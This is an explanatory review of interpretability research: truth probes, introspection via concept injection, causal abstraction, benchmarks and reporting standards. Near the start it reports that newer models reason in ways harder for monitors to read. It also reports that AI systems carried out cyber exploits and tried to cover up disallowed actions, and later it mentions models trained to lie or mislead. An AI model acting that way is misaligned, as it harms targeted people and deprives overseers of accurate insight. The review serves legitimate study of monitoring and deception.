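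The two teams differ about written reasoning. The DeepMind team found it surprisingly useful and recommends reading it before trying anything complicated. Lindsey worries that it is becoming less informative because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants better monitors that read activations directly.

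This supports part of each side's argument. Researchers solved the Gemini shutdown case in 2025 by reading the model's written reasoning, but the same method may miss more in newer models, the kind of failure Joshi and colleagues warn about. Yet Anthropic's team, which had long pursued full understanding, responded by moving towards practical applications. Potts, who had expected something like this, would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

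Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its circumstances led it to do so. These are causal questions, and a wrong answer could lead developers to fix the wrong thing. This practical work needs the stricter evidence that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

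### Evidence that could favour either side

Pragmatists would have a stronger case if the methods they chose on one generation of models kept working on the next. To test this, researchers could take a few methods, such as steering against test awareness and a probe for deception, fix every setting in advance, and repeat the same procedure on each new model alongside simple baselines and null models. If the methods had to be readjusted for each model, their earlier scores would have been a poor guide to future systems.

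The case for ambitious interpretability would be stronger if a detailed account of a network predicted a failure that behavioural tests, probes and steering had all missed, or if Gao's team could use what it learned from sparse models to explain an ordinary one. Cammarata's neurons could allow a more direct comparison. One group could use the neurons and their connections to predict how a model will answer unfamiliar prompts, while another predicts the answers from the model's past behaviour and written reasoning. Both sides should be able to accept the result, because the DeepMind team already counts a correct prediction as success on a proxy task.

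## Have philosophers' criticisms changed particular experiments?

Google DeepMind's team judges interpretability methods by whether they make progress on a concrete problem, and philosophers' advice can be judged the same way. Williams and colleagues say that philosophers have already improved research on lie detection, introspection and causal abstraction. Much of their evidence consists of citations, which alone don't show that the research improved.

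A stricter test of influence requires that the criticism came first, that the later study credits it for the relevant point, and that the design changed in the way the critic proposed. The test misses advice that researchers followed without saying so. It also can't show that researchers would have acted differently without the advice, so it matters whether other people were already proposing the same change.

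### Probes for truth

For their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", on six topics. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than the facts of one subject.

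Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had searched for a model's internal "beliefs" without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of opposite statements and trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the probe tries to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

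The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

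Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated both studies on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe again did well on new topics. The two philosophers then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies for the fourth-last layer:

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on some negations |
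|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The training data for the last column included the original versions of the test statements, along with negated statements about the other subject. An accuracy of 37.3% is worse than guessing, so the probe had probably learned something that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

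Contrast-consistent search did no better than chance, with accuracies of 50% to 57%. This is partly because a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with "not" has a loss of exactly zero. The probes in the last layer came close to this, with averages of 0.968 and 0.035 respectively. Burns and colleagues normalise the activations to prevent this, but the normalisation failed on these sentences. Their own tests had used longer and more varied pairs, though, and accuracy was only 62.1% on the one model they tested with the same basic design as LLaMA.

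Levinstein and Herrmann also raised two conceptual objections. A probe might track what is both true and commonly believed instead of what is true. They also argued, following Harding, that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

That October, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models using new datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, along with versions containing "not", "and" and "or". The negated sentences also help to separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for the negated sentences about cities, compared with 0.85 for the originals. Probes trained on both original and negated sentences generalised better, largely because they did better on other negated statements.

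They then tested whether the models use these directions. They asked a model to label a statement such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" as TRUE or FALSE, and added a truth direction to its activations at the end of the statement. For false statements, they measured the effect as

(D_altered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where each D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". If false statements average −0.6, true ones 0.6, and altered false ones 0.42, the score is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. LLaMA-2-13B had this score when the direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, with and without "not". A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33.

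A control direction, computed in the same way from likely and unlikely text with no facts in it, scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish sentences they used for this test. The intervention may therefore have worked partly by making false statements seem more likely.

Marks and Tegmark say they followed Levinstein and Herrmann in adding negations and logical combinations, so the new datasets count as a case of influence. They also obtained one dataset from the philosophers' project, and they cite Levinstein and Herrmann for the caveat that simple statements can't separate truth from what is "commonly believed".

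Marks and Tegmark's interventions don't come directly from the philosophers' criticisms, although Williams and colleagues present them as part of the response. Marks and Tegmark cite machine learning papers for the interventions and thank the computer scientist David Bau for suggestions. A philosopher co-wrote one of the cited papers, on causal abstraction, so philosophy may have influenced the interventions that way.

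*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites Levinstein and Herrmann alongside several other critiques of contrast-consistent search, one of which appeared a month before theirs. Researchers would probably have found that method's weaknesses without philosophers, but the negation test for Azaria and Mitchell's probes looks more like the philosophers' own contribution.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reused the negated city sentences in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and cited the philosophers for the original failure. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on ordinary sentences got the negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well by the middle layers. This difference between layers doesn't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann found the problem in late layers, though with a different model and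 a more complex type of probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann had also suggested that, before probing a model, researchers tell it to think hard about the sentence, which might make any representation of truth easier to find. In a very similar experiment, Poulis and colleagues told the model to judge whether each statement was correct. They found that this changed the truth directions and could help probes generalise to other factual tasks. But they cite other researchers for this part of the design, and there is no sign that Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion led to it.

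Researchers still lack a reliable lie detector. *Did you lie*, a more recent evaluation, counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and reports that most existing models trained to lie don't clearly meet this requirement. Its researchers trained 13 models for which there is better evidence of such beliefs, and every detector based on activations did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie.

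### Introspection

According to Williams and colleagues, early studies of introspection in language models measured only whether the models' reports about themselves were accurate. But a model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. For example, it might say it is bad at three-digit multiplication because its training data contain many complaints about language models' arithmetic. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Long pointed out this problem and proposed experiments that control for what a model could have learned about itself from outside sources.

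Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested the idea by comparing two models. The first model learns to predict its own behaviour, and the second learns to predict the first model's behaviour from the same number of examples. If the first still predicts itself better on new tasks, it may have access to information the second lacks. A typical question is what the second character of the model's answer to some prompt would be. The model has to reply without writing out that answer or any reasoning.

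Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common response. After training on up to 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The researchers then changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions moved towards the new behaviour. The models failed on harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story they would write.

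This case meets the test for influence more clearly than the truth probes do, because Long co-wrote the paper. It is harder to say how much of the idea was his alone. The paper cites 2023 work by Long and Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher who also co-wrote it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald object that a model might predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training or built-in tendencies. They compared what models say about sentences with the probabilities models assign to those sentences, both within a model and between models, and did not find introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, based on how an internal state causes a report, that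 doesn't require privileged access to that state.

Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first published in October 2025, avoid the problem of outside knowledge in another way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he told a model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and on some trials he added the direction for a concept such as "all caps". The model can't know from its training data whether a particular trial includes an injection. In his main example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written any text from which it could have inferred the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the success rate at about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

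Philosopher Harvey Lederman and linguist Kyle Mahowald asked what such a success involves. Adding the direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so the model might name the concept correctly without having recognised it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials.

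Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- They made the model's earlier reply the injected word ("Bread." instead of "Ok."). In one layer, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points in any layer.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers, the model mentioned the right concept less often.
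- They counted words. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

"Apple" also made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald take this repetition as evidence that the model detects a disturbance and then defaults to a common word. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they told the grading model to count loosely related guesses as correct, such as "cold" for "snow". Guesses that showed partial knowledge of the concept were therefore unlikely to be among the wrong ones. The low rate of correct identification they found is better evidence, because it counts those near misses as correct.

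The controls raise doubts about detection too. When the researchers asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, it often said yes about as frequently as it did about itself. Even in a layer where this problem was small, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in about 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An earlier version of the paper had treated layers where Qwen rarely said yes about another model as evidence of direct access. Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt also reduced Qwen's reports about itself.

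Williams and colleagues say Lederman and Mahowald's work shows that Lindsey's results establish only that a model can detect an injected concept without access to its content. That goes too far, because Lederman and Mahowald didn't test Claude. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have also found that after the injection stops, a model retains information that distinguishes the injected concept from others. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may retain this information without being able to recognise it as an injected thought.

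Lindsey and his colleagues seem to have accepted the distinction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which he co-wrote, describes the result as evidence that detection and identification involve separable mechanisms. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), also cites the distinction, but it did not determine their experiment's design. They asked models which of nine sentences had received an injection, a task they took from Ely Hahami and colleagues, who devised it because injections can make models more likely to say yes.

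Their results still support the philosophers' caution. A simple probe on OLMo 3 32B located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before training, when the weights were random, and 98.3% of the time early in training. The model itself was at chance (11.1%) early in training and was right 89.6% of the time by the end. The injection leaves an obvious trace, so a model might be able to report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

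### Interchange interventions

In causal abstraction, philosophers helped supply the theory instead of criticising a finished experiment. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies some of a network's activations from one run into another. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used it in 2020 on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, co-wrote the 2021 paper that tied the method to a formal theory of causal abstraction.

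Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two, stores the result S, and then adds the third. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the values of the neurons that supposedly store S into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If they are right, S is now 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the neurons probably don't store S. If it is 15, they seem to store the total of all three numbers. The researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right.

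Deleting the neurons would be a much weaker test, because a changed output would show only that the neurons matter, not that they hold the sum of the first two numbers. Interchange interventions clearly draw on philosophy. Lewis and Woodward both explain causation in terms of what would happen if something were different, and an interchange intervention gives S another value and checks the answer.

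But the same ideas were also available in computer science. Williams and colleagues list 13 works on causation and explanation that causal interpretability papers cite, and five are by Judea Pearl or Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists. Also in 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used Pearl's account of direct and indirect effects to study gender bias in GPT-2. They kept a sentence about a nurse as the input, set neurons to the values they would have had if the sentence had been about a man, and measured the effect on the pronoun the model predicted next. This is nearly the same swap, and Marks and Tegmark cite both 2020 papers as sources for their own patching.

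Interpretability researchers would therefore almost certainly have started swapping activations even if they had never read Woodward. They might have found the theory of abstraction too, since in 2017 machine learning researchers published a formal account of when two causal models agree, and Sander Beckers and Halpern developed another in 2019. But the two disciplines are hard to separate here, because Woodward drew on Pearl's work, and three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, helped create the mathematics of causal graphs in the early 1990s.

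Philosophers have contributed more distinctively to the question of which abstractions explain anything. Icard and Harding helped write the reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible alignment maps, which bears on that question.

### Which advice researchers took

| Philosophical contribution | Does the later work credit it for this point? | Did the design change accordingly? |
|---|---|---|
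| Test truth probes on negated sentences | Yes, Marks and Tegmark do | Yes |
| Show that the model uses the representation | No, they cite machine learning papers | Yes |
| Tell the model to consider a sentence's truth before probing | No, Poulis and colleagues cite other work | Yes |
| Control for what a model could learn about itself from outside | Yes, and Long is a co-author | Yes |
| Separate detecting an injection from identifying it | Yes, Rubin and colleagues do | No, their task came from elsewhere |
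| Define causes by what happens under interventions | Yes, along with computer scientists | Yes, but another route led to nearly the same method |

Researchers were quickest to adopt advice that came as an experiment they could copy. Adding "not" to a list of sentences takes an afternoon, and the result is easy to understand. The objection that a probe might track whether a statement is commonly believed, rather than whether it is true, was at least as important. But Marks and Tegmark could only list it as a limitation, because a better test needs statements on which truth and common belief differ and which the model clearly represents as true or false.

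The philosophers in these cases also did much of the technical work themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann trained their own probes, Long joined the team that ran the experiment, and Lederman and Mahowald ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen alone. Berger, also a philosopher, did the same in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026), testing the distinction between lying and deceiving on three open models. Some of the models reliably misled people without saying anything false. The cases are weaker evidence for involving philosophers who don't run experiments, especially since Williams and colleagues chose them because they looked like successes.

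Some of the advice remains untried. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested telling a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The right probability is 0.4, so the test could show whether a probe measures degrees of confidence or only sorts statements into true and false. Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Poulis and colleagues used it, although researchers can generate thousands of such statements without checking any facts.

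## Have benchmarks, reporting rules and peer review changed?

Marks and Tegmark added negated sentences to their datasets because two philosophers had shown that probes failed on such sentences. By late 2026, interpretability researchers had repeated the main recommendations many times and had built several tools for following them, but there was much less evidence that everyday practice across the field had changed.

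### A benchmark with users

The best evidence of adoption is for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. Researchers had often chosen their own tasks and measures for testing new methods, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was better than an old one. The benchmark fixes the tasks, the models and the inputs that supply the patched activations. Its tasks include the Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic and school science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which uses names that don't appear in the public Mary and John data.

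One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different things, how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it behaves like the full model. They start from one formula,

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 4, the ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, then f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out heads working against the correct answer might score 5, which gives an f of 1.25. It performs the task better than the network does, but that makes it a worse description of the network.

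The benchmark therefore has two scores. One is the area under f across circuit sizes, which rewards performance. The other is the area between f and 1, which penalises any departure from the network's behaviour. For each method, researchers have to submit circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so they can't report only the size that suits their method.

Random circuits serve as a null model. On the second score, where 0 is perfect, they got between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, got between 0.00 and 0.22. A method that looks for similar vectors without intervening did worse than random circuits in 3 of 11 combinations of task and model, and its scores would have been hard to interpret without that comparison.

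The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a particular variable. For example, someone might think that a model adding 17 and 25 stores a "carry the one" variable. To test this, they insert the supposed variable from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part of the activation, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

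| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder elements | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carry the one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues used the same training procedure to choose which neurons (the individual coordinates of an activation) and which autoencoder elements to swap, and concluded that the autoencoder elements did no better than the neurons. Distributed alignment search did best, as expected, because it learns its directions from examples of the kind of swap it is tested on.

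This result is a serious problem for the view that sparse autoencoders recover the variables a network computes with. But Mueller and colleagues used existing public autoencoders. They also looked only for variables they had named in advance, so the result provides little evidence about the use that Google DeepMind's team still recommends, which is finding things nobody thought to look for. The low scores for carrying may also mean that the models have no carrying variable.

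Other researchers used the benchmark in a competition at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear components substantially improved on earlier results for locating variables. This improvement is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can fit an algorithm to a network with random weights. The private test set gives some protection, since Sutter and colleagues' map did badly on new names. The organisers could learn more by fitting the winning maps to networks with random weights.

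### Confidence intervals for interventions

A benchmark score can still be partly due to luck. Researchers who run a patching experiment often watch the average as results come in, then stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid if they do this, because it assumes that they chose the number of runs in advance. Each extra check makes them more likely to stop on a result that looks good only by chance.

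*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a July 2026 paper by the biostatistician Amir Asiaee, offers confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. Researchers must first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers and choose a score that ranges from 0 to 1. For the Mary and John task, Asiaee starts with a corrupted prompt, restores some heads' activations from the original prompt, and scores how much of the lost logit difference this recovers.

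The simplest interval uses a bound from 1963. If researchers fix the number of runs n in advance and accept an error risk of δ, the true average lies within

√[log(2/δ) / 2n]

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 runs and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.030. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller risks add up to δ, so the intervals at every stopping point are all correct together with probability at least 95%. The price is a wider margin, 0.070 after 2,000 runs.

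A second version, which works like a series of bets, is much more efficient when the scores vary little. Suppose researchers want to show that the true average is above 0.90. They imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and whose money is multiplied after each run by

1 + λ(score − 0.90),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average were 0.90, the game would be fair, and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, the money grows by 3.5% a run and passes $20 after 88 runs. The researchers can then reject 0.90.

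Asiaee tested circuits with between 3 and 13 heads on GPT-2 Small. For the largest, the betting method needed 102 runs to show that the average recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. Even the three-head circuit passed after 110 runs, but this doesn't show that those heads are the whole mechanism. They are name movers, so restoring their activations restores most of the answer without showing how they select the right name. Asiaee acknowledges this limit, saying the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem.

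The choice of interventions can matter far more than the width of the interval. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer and compared the reduced network with the original. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when he swapped each remaining unit's activation with a probability of 10%, but only 69% of the time when the probability was 50%. A paper could report a very narrow interval around the 99% and still mislead readers who expected the explanation to hold under larger changes.

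The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If one kind makes up 10% of the tests they care about but 40% of those they run, each result of that kind gets a weight of one quarter. In Asiaee's experiments, sampling guided by past failures needed more runs than ordinary random sampling. The median was 118 runs rather than 88 to show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to confirm that a good explanation scored at least 0.90. The comparison used only five random seeds, but it gives researchers little reason to prefer the more complicated procedure.

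### Reviewing papers after publication

Intervals don't help if nobody checks the experiment behind them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute over the network that combines reorderings as its opening example. Both conflicting papers had passed peer review, so Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication.

One proposal is an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments. Much of this information is now scattered across Discord servers, forum posts and private messages, so newcomers may never find it. The platform would give contributors public credit, much as GitHub does for code. Users would also propose guidelines, argue about them and link to the experiments that support each side. For example, if a guideline required a particular test for circuits,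 someone who found a flaw in that test could attach the evidence, and an auditor would see the whole dispute.

The most original part of the proposal is a system that records what each claim depends on. A claim about a circuit might depend on a plot, an ablation method and an earlier finding. If another researcher refuted that finding, the system would lower its estimate of the claim's validity and alert anyone following the claim. AI agents would trace these dependencies and rerun code, and people would check the agents' work. This could make published mistakes much easier to find, but the estimates would depend on how users weighted each piece of evidence.

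Lan and colleagues anticipate the objection that practical success is enough. They reply that someone still has to define success, since a steering method may do well on one benchmark and fail on the inputs people care about. They also address the worry that standards would discourage new ideas, answering that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. Their example guidelines include testing methods on null models and reporting failures as well as successes.

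Lan and colleagues published the proposal in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a major language technology conference. They say the platform needs active users and that they have not yet recruited any. Attracting them will be difficult, because checking someone else's experiment takes time and usually brings less prestige than publishing a new one. A public record of good reviews would help only if employers and funders valued it.

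Part of the automated checking already exists. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads a study's report, reruns its code and tests whether its findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, and more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, such as a missing package or code written for activations of a different shape.

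That figure isn't an estimate for published papers, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 studies. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted any failure found in at least one run. The comparison with human reviewers is more informative. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers found, plus 51 that the reviewers missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, so a test with outside reviewers would be more convincing.

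### What NeurIPS asks for

Conferences could turn these recommendations into common practice much faster than a voluntary platform could. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether a paper's methods are appropriate and its evidence supports its claims, but doesn't tell them to check interpretability papers for null models, uncertainty estimates or identification assumptions. Reviewers can still object when these are missing, but they have no specific rule to cite.

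The guidelines include a category for negative results. Authors have to explain the result through deeper analysis and show that it contradicts a widely held belief. This could suit a paper on why a popular interpretability method fails, but is less suitable for a routine failed replication, which other researchers may also need to know about.

NeurIPS authors also fill in a checklist that covers uncertainty. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) reports that the 2021 version included a question about whether authors reported error bars, for instance across random seeds. By 2023, the question also covered "other information about the statistical significance" of experiments. The rule predates the recent position papers on interpretability and applies to machine learning in general.

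Authors can also answer "no". The copy of the form in *paper information checklist* allows this if they give a good reason, such as the amount of computation needed to produce error bars. NeurIPS likewise tells reviewers for its evaluations and datasets track that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes it easy for researchers studying sparse autoencoders to leave out error bars, since retraining the autoencoders with different seeds is slow.

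The finding about NeurIPS doesn't establish what every other conference requires, but there are signs that the gap extends beyond that conference. In May 2026, Lin and Liu were still asking NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to make authors disclose identification assumptions. Six months later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* listed established reporting practices among the things the field still needed.

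### Grades for methods and faults in papers

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their view, falsifiable claims would help developers find and fix the cause of a known fault. Reproducible claims would reveal bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and predictive claims would help developers anticipate failures that no test had yet covered.

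They illustrate reproducibility with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. In their example, a neuron appears to cause this choice, and every doctor in the data is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men. Both interpretations fit the data perfectly, so researchers can tell them apart only with new examples, such as sentences about female doctors or male patients.

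Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods. One is concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have labelled and then use those concepts to produce an answer.

| Methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

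None meets all three standards. The low grade for sparse autoencoders' reproducibility is well supported, because their features vary with the data and, as Paulo and Belrose showed, with the starting weights. But Lee and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the grades, and some are hard to defend. For example, they give probing a "yes" for reproducibility, although they want interpretations to hold on unfamiliar data and the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated sentences.

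The table also leaves out activation patching and circuits, which are central to mechanistic interpretability. Grading a method for falsifiability is odd too, because only the claims researchers make when they use it can be falsified. From the same probe, a researcher could claim that it "detects false statements about cities, including negated ones", which is easy to test, or that it "finds something related to truth", which is much harder to refute.

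*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, is more useful to someone planning an experiment. It describes five common faults in interpretability papers:

- Researchers use incompatible measures for methods with overlapping uses, such as autoencoders and steering vectors.
- They report carefully chosen examples and leave out failures.
- They don't compare a new method with simple alternatives, random activations or individual neurons.
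- They seldom report how much results depend on random seeds and other settings.
- They give more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it matches the network.

The survey calls the frameworks of Lan and colleagues and of Ayonrinde and Jaburi "largely conceptual", and gives formulas for its own criteria. Necessity is the share of performance lost when a researcher ablates some components, and sufficiency is the share that remains when only those components are active. The name movers in the Mary and John task have a necessity of only 0.05, while the 26-head circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87. The survey recommends comparing such scores with those of random components of the same size.

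Another formula measures whether an intervention affects only the intended behaviour:

specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects on all tested behaviours|.

If an intervention changes the target by 0.6 and each of two other behaviours by 0.1, its specificity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the researcher then tests ten more behaviours and each changes by 0.02, the score falls to 0.6, even though the intervention is the same. Specificity scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers tested the same behaviours.

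*Understanding AI from the Inside* also gives a five-step procedure. Researchers define the behaviour and what would count as success, choose baselines, repeat the method with different seeds and settings, apply all five of the survey's criteria, and report failures as well as favourable results. The fifth criterion, human interpretability, requires studies of whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour or repair the model. The survey acknowledges that such studies are slow and expensive, that its thresholds may be arbitrary, and that the full procedure may require too many resources for large projects. None of the steps requires researchers to list their identification assumptions, so a paper could follow the whole procedure without meeting Lin and Liu's standard.

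These calls for reform also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Fazl Barez, who led the survey, co-wrote the papers by Lan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues. Lan and Oozeer also co-wrote the survey. Their shared view may well be justified, but their agreement is weak evidence that researchers across the field have reached it too.

### Where the new standards came from

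Philosophers' influence is easiest to see in the benchmark's test for variables, which relies on causal abstraction. The benchmark's leaderboards and private test data follow a long tradition in machine learning. Asiaee's intervals come from statistics. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, gives formal conditions for a mechanistic interpretation, inspired by methods for analysing computer programs.

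Lee and colleagues cite the philosopher Karl Popper on falsifiability, but they take most of that argument from Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who criticised interpretability research on these grounds in 2020. The demand for null models arose in large part from the field's own failures. Lan and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues on sanity checks for saliency maps.

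Some prominent 2026 studies of Anthropic's models include safeguards like those the reformers want. The introspection experiments had control trials without an injection, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Wes Gurnee and colleagues' method for reading concepts from activations worked best between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, according to the survey.

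The control trials act as a null model for false reports of an injection, the independent checks test particular findings, and the range of layers indicates where readers should expect Gurnee and colleagues' method to work. None of these safeguards replaces an uncertainty estimate. Careful experimenters might have included all three without reading any of the position papers, so they are better evidence of good practice than of the reformers' influence.
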